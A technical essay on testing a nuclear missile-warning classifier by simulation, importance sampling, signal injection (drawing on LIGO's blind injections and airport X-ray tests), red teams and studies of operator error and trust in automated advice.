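A second simulator, built by a separate team and preferably from different intelligence, can reduce circularity. If the classifier misses 0.1% of attacks in one simulator and 8% in the other, the distance between the two simulators is at least 0.079. At least one of them must then be 0.0395 or more from reality, because if both were closer than that, they would be less than 0.079 apart. Evaluators cannot tell from the disagreement which simulator is wrong, but it gives them a reason to investigate.

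Agreement between two teams is weaker evidence because they may rely on the same photographs, intercepted signals and textbook on exhaust plumes. Since the Defense Intelligence Agency is the final authority on foreign forces in every Pentagon simulation, it may also have steered both teams towards the same estimate.

Evaluators can also vary the threat model. DOT&E has urged the Missile Defense Agency to develop *parametric* threats, which let testers change a missile's features quickly and methodically instead of waiting years for a new model. In the brightness example, the miss rate was 2.3% if the exhaust was as bright as the threat model assumed. It would be 50% if the exhaust were two-thirds as bright and 84% if it were half as bright. Evaluators could then ask intelligence analysts whether a real missile's exhaust might be a third dimmer than they had estimated. Analysts are much more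 likely to be able to answer that than to estimate the miss rate directly.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with five possible values each make nearly ten million combinations, and trying them all at one second per run would take almost four months. The manual on simulation recommends designs that spread fewer runs evenly across the possible values. These designs can miss a narrow weak spot between the chosen points.

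A simulator also varies only the features that someone thought to include. One that varies only brightness, burn time and launch site will never produce an attack that begins with drones destroying the radars.

### Searching for rare misses with importance sampling

If the classifier rarely misses simulated attacks, ordinary random runs find misses inefficiently. Suppose the simulator draws each missile's brightness from a bell curve, and the classifier fails to detect missiles that are at least four standard deviations dimmer than average. Only about one simulated attack in 31,600 is that dim. To estimate the miss rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, evaluators would need about 3.2 million runs.

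*Importance sampling* reaches the same precision with far fewer. The evaluators deliberately draw from a different curve, on which misses are common, and then correct for having done so. Here they could centre the new curve four standard deviations below average brightness, so that about half the runs end in a miss. They give each miss a weight equal to its probability density under the original curve, p(x), divided by its density under the new one, q(x):

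estimated miss rate = (1 ÷ n) × the sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over all misses in n runs

A missile four standard deviations dimmer than average gets a weight of about 0.0003, and dimmer missiles get smaller weights. The weights correct for the oversampling, so the estimate is right on average. In this example, about 450 runs give the same precision as 3.2 million ordinary ones.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proved that if evaluators don't know where all the misses are, the method can give an estimate that is far too low while the usual error checks look normal. The paper's example has failures at both ends of a bell curve. A warning classifier could have the same pattern if a filter for sunlit clouds also discarded missiles at least three standard deviations brighter than average. Those missiles would make up about 0.135% of simulated attacks, over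 40 times as many as those missed for being too dim.

Runs centred on dim missiles would almost never include a missile that bright, so they would give an estimated miss rate of about 0.003%, with a small margin of error, when the true simulated rate was 0.138%. Ordinary sampling would do better, because 10,000 runs would include about 14 misses. Evaluators should therefore check the targeted runs against some ordinary ones.

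Arief and colleagues propose a safer version. They train a neural network to predict which conditions lead to failure, and deliberately set the boundary wide. They then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that wider region, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is guaranteed only if the failures follow a certain geometric pattern. The longer paper, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, also assumes that evaluators know how likely each input to the simulator is. This is reasonable for a driving algorithm, one of its test cases, because engineers can record how other cars behave. There are no nuclear attacks to record, so those probabilities are part of the threat model.

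Importance sampling finds misses only among simulated attacks. It could reveal that the classifier fails on a rare combination of dim exhaust and bright cloud, and engineers could then fix the fault. But if the threat model gives a type of missile zero probability, the method gives every miss of that missile zero weight.

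## Inserting artificial attacks into real sensor data

In a full simulation, the clouds, glare and sensor noise are as artificial as the missiles. Engineers can avoid part of this problem through *injection*, which means inserting an artificial attack signal into real data or a working system. If they add 300 simulated exhaust plumes to last week's satellite data, only the plumes depend on the threat model. The sunlit clouds, ageing pixels and data-link dropouts are real conditions that the classifier faces in service.

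The real miss rate can exceed the simulated one by up to d, the distance between real and simulated attacks. That distance comes partly from errors in the simulated background and partly from errors in the simulated missiles. Inserting simulated missiles into real sensor data removes most of the background error but does not reduce the missile error.

The operational record does not show whether the Soviet filter for reflected sunlight also removed real launches. Engineers could test this by inserting artificial launches beside sunlit clouds in recorded data and counting how many the filter discards.

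### Points of insertion

A signal can enter the system at any of five points, and the test covers only what lies downstream.

| Point of insertion | What engineers insert | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stimulus | Infrared light aimed at a satellite, or a false echo returned to a radar | Any difference between the stimulus and a real missile |
| Detector electronics | An electrical signal in the circuits behind the detector | The optics or antenna, and the detector |
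| Raw data | Extra brightness in the image frames | The whole sensor |
| Extracted features | A list of each object's brightness, position and speed | The sensor, and the software that finds objects in the frames |
| Warning messages | Finished launch reports | Everything that produces launch reports, usually including the classifier |

Suppose the sensor and the image processing lose 10% of missiles before the software extracts any features, and the classifier misses 1% of the rest. Evaluators who insert artificial features will measure a miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 10.9%.

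A physical stimulus tests the most equipment but is slow and expensive, whereas engineers can insert raw data thousands of times a day. They can combine the two methods, as physicists do at LIGO, a pair of American observatories that look for gravitational waves. These waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. Each observatory has two arms four kilometres long with mirrors at the ends, and a passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other.

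In a *hardware injection*, a device pushes one of LIGO's mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave. In a *software injection*, analysts add the signal to the data afterwards. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) explains that LIGO uses hardware injections to validate the software ones, and large numbers of software injections to measure how well its searches perform.

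Pushing a detector's mirror does not exactly reproduce the effect of a gravitational wave, because the device exerts a force on the mirror and a wave does not. Biwer and colleagues say that physicists understand the resulting difference in the detector's response well and that it matters only at high frequencies. Their device, which pushes with laser light, was also too weak to imitate the high-frequency end of the signal from a merger of two neutron stars about 330 million light-years away. Physical tests of a warning satellite would have similar limits. A lamp on the ground can produce the right amount of infrared light, but it doesn't climb through the atmosphere or accelerate as a missile does.

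### Measuring detection against signal strength

Evaluators can measure a classifier's detection probability on a copy of the live data in five steps:

1. Copy the sensor stream to a separate machine that runs the exact software version in service, so that no artificial signal reaches the operational system.
2. Choose a type of missile and a range of brightnesses. Draw launch times and places at random, so that the signals fall on clear sky, cloud and glare in their natural proportions.
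3. Pass each signal through a model of the sensor, which adds blur and the random variation of the signal's own light. Then add the result to the raw frames.
4. Run the software at its normal threshold, both with and without the signal. The second run shows how many reports it would have made anyway.
5. At each brightness, divide the number of signals reported by the number inserted.

The results form a *detection-efficiency curve*. For example, the earlier classifier has a threshold of 4 and gives attacks of the expected brightness a score of about 6. Suppose glare affects a tenth of the data and doubles the spread of the scores.

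| Brightness, compared with the threat model | Reported in clear conditions | Reported in glare | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (nothing inserted) | 0.003% | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 16% | 31% | 17% |
| 67% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 96.4% |
| 150% | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A simulation that left out glare would give the second column, with a miss rate of 2.3% at the expected brightness. Injecting artificial attacks into real data would give the last column, with a miss rate of 3.6%.

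The curve doesn't depend on the intelligence estimate, so analysts can revise the estimate without anyone running the software again. If they expect 80% of missiles to have full brightness and 20% to have two-thirds of it, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 3.6% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%. If they change the shares to 60% and 40%, it rises to about 22%. But the curve applies only to missiles that differ from the inserted ones in brightness alone. Signals made from one template, or inserted into the same hour of data, are correlated, so thousands of them may give only as much information as a few independent trials.

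Physicists at LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector near Pisa, used such curves before anyone had detected a gravitational wave. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the second joint LIGO-Virgo run* (2012) lists the strengths at which a search recovered 50% and 90% of inserted signals. For one typical signal, the 90% strength was about five times the 50% strength, and for another it was 14 times. The detectors respond weakly to waves from some directions, so even a strong wave may leave a faint trace. A warning satellite has a similar weakness where clouds block its view, and evaluators who knew only the 50% strength would underestimate this weakness. The physicists also shifted their curves towards signals 8% stronger to allow for calibration errors.

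### The "Big Dog" injection of 2010

By 2010 the gravitational-wave detector LIGO had years of data but, like a nuclear warning system, no real example of the event it was built to detect. Its physicists used *blind injections*, artificial signals added to the data without identifying them to the people or software being tested. A few colleagues could secretly insert several signals, one or none, and they kept a record in an envelope that would stay sealed until the searches were complete.

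On 16 September 2010, software reported a strong signal within minutes of its arrival. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists called it the Big Dog. According to LIGO, they knew it might be artificial but treated it as real and alerted astronomers, who looked for an afterglow with telescopes and found none.

Two kinds of search then assessed the signal. A *template search* compares the data with a bank of predicted signals, and a *burst search* looks for any short disturbance that appears in several detectors at once. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes the template search. To find how often noise alone would produce a match, the analysts shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's. A real wave reaches both sites within about a hundredth of a second,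 so any match after a shift of five seconds or more must be a coincidence.

With 100 shifts, they could say only that noise would produce such a match less than once in 23 years. They then shifted four months of data by every possible multiple of five seconds, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of data. Five matches were at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one every 40,000 years. The search had six ways to produce a candidate, so they divided the 40,000 years by six and reported a false alarm rate of one in 7,000 years.

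All five matches paired the Big Dog's own trace in one detector with noise in the other. When the analysts left out eight seconds of data around the signal, they found no match as strong. The estimate therefore depended on whether they counted the candidate as part of its own background.

The burst search gave the Big Dog a much higher false alarm rate. *Blind Injection Studies in LVC* (Hayama 2011) puts it at one in 3.27 years, and the published analysis, which allowed for all the searches, puts it at one in 1.1 years. The threshold was one in eight years for each frequency band, so the burst search did not count the Big Dog as a detection. Yet a rapid version of this search had first reported the event in September, which shows that a threshold low enough for a quick alert can be far too low for a firm conclusion.

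Real noise made the test harder than a clean simulation would have been. Nine seconds before the Big Dog signal, one detector recorded a loud noise burst of a kind it picked up 10 to 30 times a day. Hayama reports that this burst caused two other analyses to miss the signal. One got the normal noise level wrong, and the other picked out the burst instead of the signal. When analysts ran the second program on the right moment, the signal was clear. Engineers would not have found either fault by testing with simulated smooth noise.

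The physicists wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was artificial. In a later talk, LIGO (2017) described the collaboration's first agreement on its standards for a detection as a success.

The injection contained two mistakes. The team that inserted the signal used old software with an outdated model of the wave, so a neutron star merging with a black hole looked like two black holes. A sign error in the signal for one detector also made it appear to come from the wrong part of the sky. Once the analysts allowed for both errors, they recovered the right values. A similar mistake in a missile-warning test could give two satellites contradictory launch points. If the classifier then rejected the launch as impossible, evaluators would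 record a miss caused by a fault in the test.

### Injections that the searches missed or nobody recorded

*All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) reports that a burst search in an earlier run found one blindly injected signal, the only event to pass its tests. An automatic data-quality check rejected another because the ground was shaking at one site. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), the analysts would probably have investigated further and ruled out the shaking as the cause. A warning crew would not have the weeks that those analysts would have had to investigate.

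Hayama also describes a simulated signal from a pulsar, a spinning star that gives off a steady wave. The existing software could not detect the signal because it lasted only about 20 days, much less than the period the software analysed as a whole. A narrower follow-up search found it, but that search began after the organisers had revealed the injection, so its success is weaker evidence than a blind detection.

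Injections can also contaminate the record if nobody logs them. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) ran modern software on LIGO's old data and found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars in June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce a candidate this strong less than once in a billion years. Then they checked the channel that controlled one of the mirrors and found that someone had pushed the mirror at that moment. The public list of injections did not include the event.

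The false alarm estimate was not necessarily wrong, since it covered only noise. But an archive of warning data could have a similar problem. If an artificial attack stayed in the operational record without a label, developers might later train a classifier on it as an example of "no attack".

In the same study, Fong and colleagues used archived data to compare old and new software. They found that the modern search would detect about 55 times as many events as the old ones if both allowed one false alarm in 7,000 years. At the much looser threshold that matched the original searches' null results, the modern search was no more sensitive than the old ones. An evaluator who compared two versions at only one threshold could therefore misjudge how they compare at another.

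### Seven signals in the NINJA-2 study

Before LIGO reopened with better detectors, physicists wanted to know how well its existing searches would perform. *Testing gravitational-wave searches with numerical relativity waveforms* (2009) reports a first attempt, in which they added signals to simulated noise. The noise was unrealistic because it had none of the sudden bursts that occur in real detectors.

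*The NINJA-2 project* (2014) took two months of real data from gravitational-wave detectors and adjusted the noise at each frequency to match what was expected from the new detectors. Bursts of noise in the original data survived the adjustment, though slightly distorted. The project then inserted seven signals from merging black holes, calculated from Einstein's equations. The analysts knew that the data contained artificial signals but not how many, when or of what kind.

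The template search recovered six of the seven signals, each with an estimated false alarm rate below one in 5,000 years. It missed the weakest, in which both black holes were spinning rapidly against the direction of their orbit. The search may have missed this signal because it was weak or because none of the templates included spin, and one case is not enough to tell which. The burst search recovered only one signal.

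Seven signals are also too few to estimate a miss rate. Even if they were independent and typical, one miss in seven would give an upper bound of about 52% at 95% confidence. The team therefore ran a separate, non-blind test with about 42,000 signals for each of 60 different mergers, some 2.5 million in all. This test provided the efficiency curves and showed that leaving spin out of the templates could reduce the search's sensitivity by up to about 15% for heavy, fast-spinning pairs. The blind test was meant to check whether people and software together would recognise a signal they were not expecting.

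### The first real signal, in September 2015

The first real gravitational wave to be detected came from two merging black holes. It arrived on 14 September 2015, four days before the new detectors were due to begin their first official run. Four rapid searches were running, two that used templates and two that looked for bursts. Coherent WaveBurst, a burst search, detected the wave first, three minutes after the detectors collected the data, according to *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016). The other burst search also reported it.

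The rapid template searches did not report GW150914. *Localization and broadband follow-up of the gravitational-wave transient GW150914* (2016) explains that they looked only for mergers involving a neutron star, which are lighter. The LSC-Virgo Data Analysis Council's *GW150914 Detection Case* (2015) gives the searches' limits as 15 times the Sun's mass for the pair's total mass and 5 times for its *chirp mass*, a combination of the two masses that governs how the signal's pitch rises. GW150914 had a total mass of about 70 times the Sun's and a chirp mass of about 30 times.

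Slower searches used nearly 250,000 templates, which covered much heavier pairs, and found the signal easily. By one search's estimate, noise would produce a similar signal less than once in 10,000 years. The method was therefore sound, but the rapid version's list of templates was too narrow.

LIGO's first real event is its strongest evidence of what injection can miss. A rapid template search tested only with artificial signals inside its mass range could have scored almost perfectly and still missed that event. Similarly, a classifier trained on known missiles could miss a new type launched by an adversary. A second detector that looks for any unusual source of heat might catch it, but would probably be less sensitive to familiar missiles, just as LIGO's burst search rated the Big Dog far lower than the template search did.

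The physicists then had to rule out another blind injection. No blind injection programme was under way, and the Council says that nobody had the technical means to produce a credible injection at the time. The control channels showed no artificial push. When the team later inserted similar signals, the searches recovered them correctly. According to Biwer and colleagues, LIGO made no blind injections in that first run and planned none for future runs.

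### Weapons in X-ray images and sources in radiation data

Airport security uses injection to test human screeners. *Threat image projection* inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into an X-ray of a passenger's real bag. If the screener flags it, the machine shows that the weapon was artificial. The airport can then count how many of these artificial weapons each screener misses.

Software that inserts a gun into an X-ray image of a bag has to multiply the two images, not add them. If half the rays pass through the bag and a fifth pass through the gun, a tenth pass through both. The same rule applies to scans of cargo containers.

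Frequent injections can change the performance they are supposed to measure, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A crew that sees an artificial attack every day may therefore be less likely to miss one than it would be to miss a real attack after years without any. Fixed software does not have this problem, but a classifier that retrains itself on recent data could.

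Teams searching for stolen or lost radioactive material can insert artificial sources into recordings from a detector on a vehicle. A real background is valuable because natural radiation changes from street to street and with the weather. Radiation from separate sources adds up, so the software can draw a random number of extra counts for the artificial source and add them to the recorded ones.

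Suppose a detector normally records 100 counts a second and raises an alarm at 150. If an artificial source adds an average of 50 counts to the recorded data, the alarm will go off about half the time. But if the real source is in a lorry, the lorry will also block some of the natural radiation from the road. If it blocks 20%, the real average will be 130 counts, and the detector will raise an alarm only about 4% of the time. The test overstates detection because it omits the lorry's effect on the background, even though the source and the background are each accurate.

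### Insertion artefacts and how to find them

An *insertion artefact* is a trace left by inserting the signal. A simulated plume might have a faint square edge where the software pasted it into the frame, or brightness values with decimals where the sensor records only whole numbers. It might always begin at the start of a frame. A classifier trained on injected attacks could learn to recognise these artefacts rather than the missile. It would then score almost perfectly on new injections from the same tool but might miss a real attack, which has no such artefacts.

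LIGO's physicists encountered several artefacts when they used artificial signals. In the first NINJA study, many calculated signals were too short to represent lighter black holes, because they would have begun abruptly in the middle of the detectors' frequency range. During LIGO's 2015 run, the system that imitated pulsars sometimes fell behind and stopped suddenly, which created a high-frequency disturbance. A bug in the same programme was also producing a small jolt every 20 seconds at one site when the first real gravitational wave arrived. The nearest jolt was more than four seconds away from the wave, so it did no harm, but the case is a good reason to insert test signals into a copy of the data.

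Evaluators can look for artefacts in several ways:

- **Insert nothing.** Run the whole insertion process with the signal's brightness set to zero. The classifier should report attacks only as often as it does on untouched data, which was 0.23% in the earlier table. If it reports 5%, it is reacting to the process.
- **Insert harmless events.** Use the same tool to add space launches and reflections. If the classifier calls them attacks but handles real ones correctly, the tool is probably leaving a trace.
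- **Keep the trace and remove the missile.** Restore the original pixels where the plume was, and leave those around it as the tool left them. The classifier should no longer report an attack.
- **Copy a real launch.** Insert an artificial version of a recorded test flight into similar data from another day. If a separate program can tell the copies from real recordings, engineers should find out what it is using.
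- **Change the method.** Compare a digital insertion with a physical stimulus of the same strength, or with a tool from another team. The detection rates should agree.

The first test can miss artefacts that grow with the signal, such as an edge around a bright plume, which disappears when the brightness is zero. Engineers should therefore also measure the signal that was actually injected. LIGO, for example, uses a light sensor to record how hard the laser pushed the mirror. After the 2015 detection, analysts subtracted the best-fitting template from the data and found no obvious structure in what remained. The same check on data containing an injected missile could reveal a leftover edge.

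### Effects of an attack on its own background

Adding an artificial plume to recorded data leaves out how a real plume would have interacted with the scene and the sensor, unless engineers model those effects. A real missile might rise through a cloud that blocks 90% of its light, so adding the plume at full brightness would make it ten times too bright. A very bright plume might also overload nearby pixels or make the sensor adjust its sensitivity. A physical stimulus can trigger these sensor responses, just as pushing on LIGO's mirror triggers its control system, but it won't reproduce the dimming caused by the cloud.

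A satellite report may also cause a radar to point in a new direction, but the recording contains only what the radar detected without that report. To test both sensors together, engineers would have to insert consistent signals into each sensor's data and simulate the radar's response, which requires some of the modelling that injection was meant to avoid.

Attackers would also change the background deliberately, by jamming satellites or destroying radars. Sensor data recorded in peacetime lacks these changes, and inserting artificial missiles doesn't add them. Evaluators could simulate them by removing a radar's data or adding interference, but they would have to take the details from the threat model. Any mistake in that model, including one that the developers had already trained the classifier on, would carry over into the test.

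Injecting artificial attacks into the live warning system would test more of these connections, as well as the crews. But LIGO's physicists could debate the Big Dog signal for six months before opening the envelope that revealed it was artificial, whereas a warning crew has only minutes, and commanders might mistake the test data for a real attack.

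## Red teams and exercises on the warning system

Evaluators who write artificial attacks usually work from the threat model. A *red team* is a group that chooses attacks to defeat the system. It may try *evasion*, making a real attack look harmless, or *spoofing*, making the system report an attack that isn't happening. Evasion can expose misses, and spoofing can expose false alarms that peacetime data would never produce.

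Red teams are useful mainly because they think of cases the designers missed. A member who had followed the 2026 war, for example, might suggest an attack that opens with drone strikes on the radars. Evaluators then have to ask intelligence analysts whether an adversary could carry out the attack, because a team without constraints may invent missiles that nobody could build.

### Why a red team's success rate is not a miss rate

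Suppose there are several kinds of attack. The classifier misses a share m₁ of the first kind, m₂ of the second, and so on. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of real attacks that would be of each kind, then

miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

A red team's success rate is also a weighted average of the classifier's miss rates for different kinds of attack, but the weights are the shares of attempts the team spends on each kind, which it chooses in order to win. If a classifier missed 90% of attacks of two kinds and 0.5% of attacks of 98 other kinds, its overall miss rate would be about 2.3% if all 100 kinds were equally likely. A red team that had discovered the two weak kinds and spent 80% of its attempts on them would succeed about 72% of the time, while a team that never thought of them would succeed 0.5% of the time.

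A real adversary who knew of a kind of attack that the classifier handles poorly would succeed 90% of the time. The red team's success rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate the adversary's, depending on whether the red team knows more or less about such weaknesses than the adversary does.

A miss that the team can repeat proves that the tested system has a weakness, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the system has none. If evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a serious weakness exists, and that the team would find it 60% of the time, a fruitless search lowers the chance to about 29%. A second fruitless search lowers it to about 14% if the new team works independently, but leaves it at 29% if the new team repeats the old team's ideas.

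The 60% is a guess unless evaluators measure it. They could plant known flaws in a test copy of the software and count how many the team finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. They could also compare two teams' findings. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's weaknesses. If its 10 are also half of all weaknesses, there are 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so four remain unfound. This estimate is probably too low, because some weaknesses are hard for every team to find.

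Evaluators can add each successful red-team attack to the *scenario bank*, the stored set of artificial nuclear attacks and non-attacks they use to test the classifier. Once developers have fixed the software against a red-team attack, evaluators can reuse that attack to check that the fix still works. However, it no longer fairly tests how the classifier handles surprises, so each recertification needs new red-team attacks.

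### Planted insiders in a company's records

Organisations that watch for malicious employees also have very few real cases to test on. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, used the records of about 5,500 people at an unnamed company, with some 5.5 million logged actions a day. They treated all this activity as legitimate because malicious insiders are rare.

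An independent red team wrote scenarios based on documented crimes. It picked real employees whose normal work suited each role and added malicious actions to their records. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired to steal the company's intellectual property and start a rival firm. The researchers received the answers only after producing their results.

Each detection method's score was the probability that it would rank a random malicious case above a random innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the best methods reached about 0.98. A method with a high score can still miss many malicious cases. One method scored 0.97 on the September data, which contained 98 malicious "user-days", each covering one person's activity on one day. Its 5,000 most suspicious user-days included only 72 of the 98, so analysts who checked all 5,000 would have missed more than a quarter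 of the malicious ones.

The red team's choice of scenario also affected which methods looked good. A method based on web browsing scored about 0.5 because the thieves in the scenario made little use of the web. If they had uploaded the files to a website, it might have been among the best. Another method, designed to catch the leader of such a conspiracy, ranked one user first but excluded 33 of the 98 user-days because they did not fit its assumptions. Senator and colleagues warn that such measures are "only as perceptive as the ground truth they employ", and they recommend repeating the tests with different planted cases.

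The two months of data contained only six instances of the main scenario, all variations on one story. If the correlation between them were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as two independent trials. The study is good evidence that a red team can hide realistic cases in live records, but it can't show how many real insiders the methods would miss.

### Covert tests at American airports

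In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security had staff try to carry hidden weapons and fake explosives through airport checkpoints. The official results are secret, but screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, according to an ABC News report cited by Fortune (2015).

The testers chose what to hide and how to hide it, so the 70 tests don't give a failure rate for real smugglers. If the tests had been a random sample of smuggling attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 88% to 99%. Good Morning America reported that the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, told Congress in 2013 that the agency's own red team were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. By contrast, Inspector General John Roth said his testers were auditors with "no specialized training or skill",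 in a hearing reported by Naylor (2015).

A 96% failure rate is much more worrying if the testers were untrained auditors than if they were experts who knew the procedures. A trained attacker should do at least as well as an untrained auditor, whereas a system that experts usually beat might still catch most ordinary smugglers.

In one test, the metal detector went off, but the officers who then searched the tester by hand missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Roth blamed a mixture of technology, procedures and human error. His office had also tested checked-baggage screening in 2014. Roth (2015) told Congress that the TSA had no process for finding out why equipment had failed those baggage tests. It also could not independently check whether its explosive detectors still met the required standard, even after more than $550 million of investment since 2009.

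If a red team simulates a missile attack and the warning system doesn't report it, the fault could lie with the sensor, the classifier or the crew. Engineers need a log of what each one did. Otherwise, they may retrain a classifier that was right.

In the year to September 2025, testers carried out adversarial cyber assessments, in which they act as attackers, on two of the network's radars, an AN/TPY-2 and the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska. They also carried out a cooperative assessment of the early-warning radar at Fylingdales, England, working with the operators to look for weaknesses that an insider or someone nearby could exploit. But DOT&E says that nobody has rigorously tested cyber-attacks on the whole missile defence system in realistic conditions. The Missile Defense Agency has struggled to run such tests at full scale, partly because equipment was unavailable or could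 not be tested as configured. All these tests concern computer security, so even a good result would not show whether the classifier can recognise an unusual attack.

### The crew's misses

The classifier may recognise an attack that people then dismiss. Something similar happened on 7 December 1941, when two American privates in Hawaii were using a radar mainly for practice. They detected more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away, checked the equipment and found no faults. Headquarters told them that the aircraft were friendly bombers, but they were part of the Japanese force that attacked Pearl Harbor that morning. *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley of the National Defense University, uses the case to argue that operators look for harmless explanations when they consider an attack unlikely.

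In laboratory experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a related problem called the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images, like X-rays of luggage, for tools. The miss rate was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a later account from Wolfe's laboratory, gives the lower figure as 2% and reports that false alarms fell as misses rose, so the volunteers behaved much like a classifier with a raised threshold.

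Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in an announced test and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed at work.

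The two conditions differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because the radiologists in the announced test knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so the rarity of cancer remains the most likely explanation. An evaluator of a warning crew faces the same difference between announced exercises and ordinary shifts.

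Suppose a classifier misses 1% of attacks, and the crew wrongly dismisses 12% of its correct attack reports in an exercise but 30% in service. Together, the classifier and crew would miss about 13% of attacks in the exercise and 31% in service, but an evaluator who tested only the classifier would report a 1% miss rate in both cases. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has published real ones for a warning crew.

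Missile-warning crews see launches routinely, whereas radiologists seldom see cancers when screening. For the crews, only a nuclear attack is rare. The low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that seldom appear, may therefore barely affect whether crews notice a missile but strongly affect whether they believe that a set of missiles is an attack.

People can miss most targets that are very rare. Players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some misses may come from haste. In an experiment in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people caught many of their own misses when they could correct an answer. A later radar report may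 give a warning crew a similar chance to correct a miss.

Practice can help people spot rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the other Ts, with no significant rise in false alarms. But in another experiment, where the students looked for both a T and an O, they improved mostly at finding the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Crews who practise mainly against a massed Russian attack may therefore be no better at recognising a small attack by submarines.

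Inserting extra targets is not always the best remedy either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it worked no better than having two people check each scan.

### When the software contradicts the raw data

A crew can also fail by believing the software too readily. One survey experiment put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each person read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators per crisis, and had one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

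Some participants saw only the indicators. Others also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, though the experimenter had written it. One group received sensible assessments in all four practice crises, while another received one with an obvious mistake. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

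| Group | Share who launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once in practice | 9.1% |

The percentages probably represent only 3, 11 and 4 people. No group received the same advice from a human, so the experiment can't separate trust in AI from trust in any adviser. Most participants also had no relevant expertise. Real officers might be more careful, or they might trust a system more after years of correct reports than these participants did after four correct reports.

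The result concerns false alarms. To measure the miss rate, evaluators would need to run the opposite test, in which the raw data suggest an attack and the software reports nothing. They should run both tests on the same crews, because training that reduces one kind of error can increase the other. Seeing the AI fail once seems to have protected participants from its bad advice, but a crew that has learned to doubt the software may also doubt a correct warning.

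### Two drills that looked real

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from the test disk mentioned earlier, which contained a simulated attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the President's airborne command post, without the President aboard. Officers found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and concluded that there was no attack.

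The 1980 chip failure was easier to recognise as a fault because the numbers of missiles made no sense. The 1979 data made sense because programmers had written them to resemble an attack, but the lack of any matching report from the sensors showed that they were false. A more realistic test that inserted the simulated attack into the raw sensor data would have removed that clue too.

Hawaii's false alarm of 13 January 2018 began with a drill at the state's emergency management agency. A supervisor played a recorded message to the incoming shift. The message opened and closed with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". According to federal investigators, the officer who sent the alert said he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm when prompted. People across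 the state received phone alerts that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones.

No sensor or classifier was involved in the Hawaii alarm. The drill came as a surprise to the officer, which made it realistic. He missed the spoken notice that it was a drill. The confirmation screen could not prevent the mistake because he already believed the attack was real. The agency later required a second person to approve an alert.

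### Safeguards and what they cost

These failures suggest several safeguards. Each makes a test safer by removing something that a real attack would involve.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the test then leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate computers, with no link to outgoing lines | Test data reaching other command posts, as in 1979 | The live lines, the other posts and the working system under load |
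| An "exercise" label on every screen and message | A crew acting on a drill, as in Hawaii | How the crew behaves when it believes the attack |
| A label that only machines can read | Test reports leaving the building | Whether the lines would carry a report without a label |
| A supervisor who stops the report before release | Alerts to forces or the public | The release itself and everyone who would receive it |
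| A second crew that watches the real data | A real attack going unnoticed during the test | The usual staffing |

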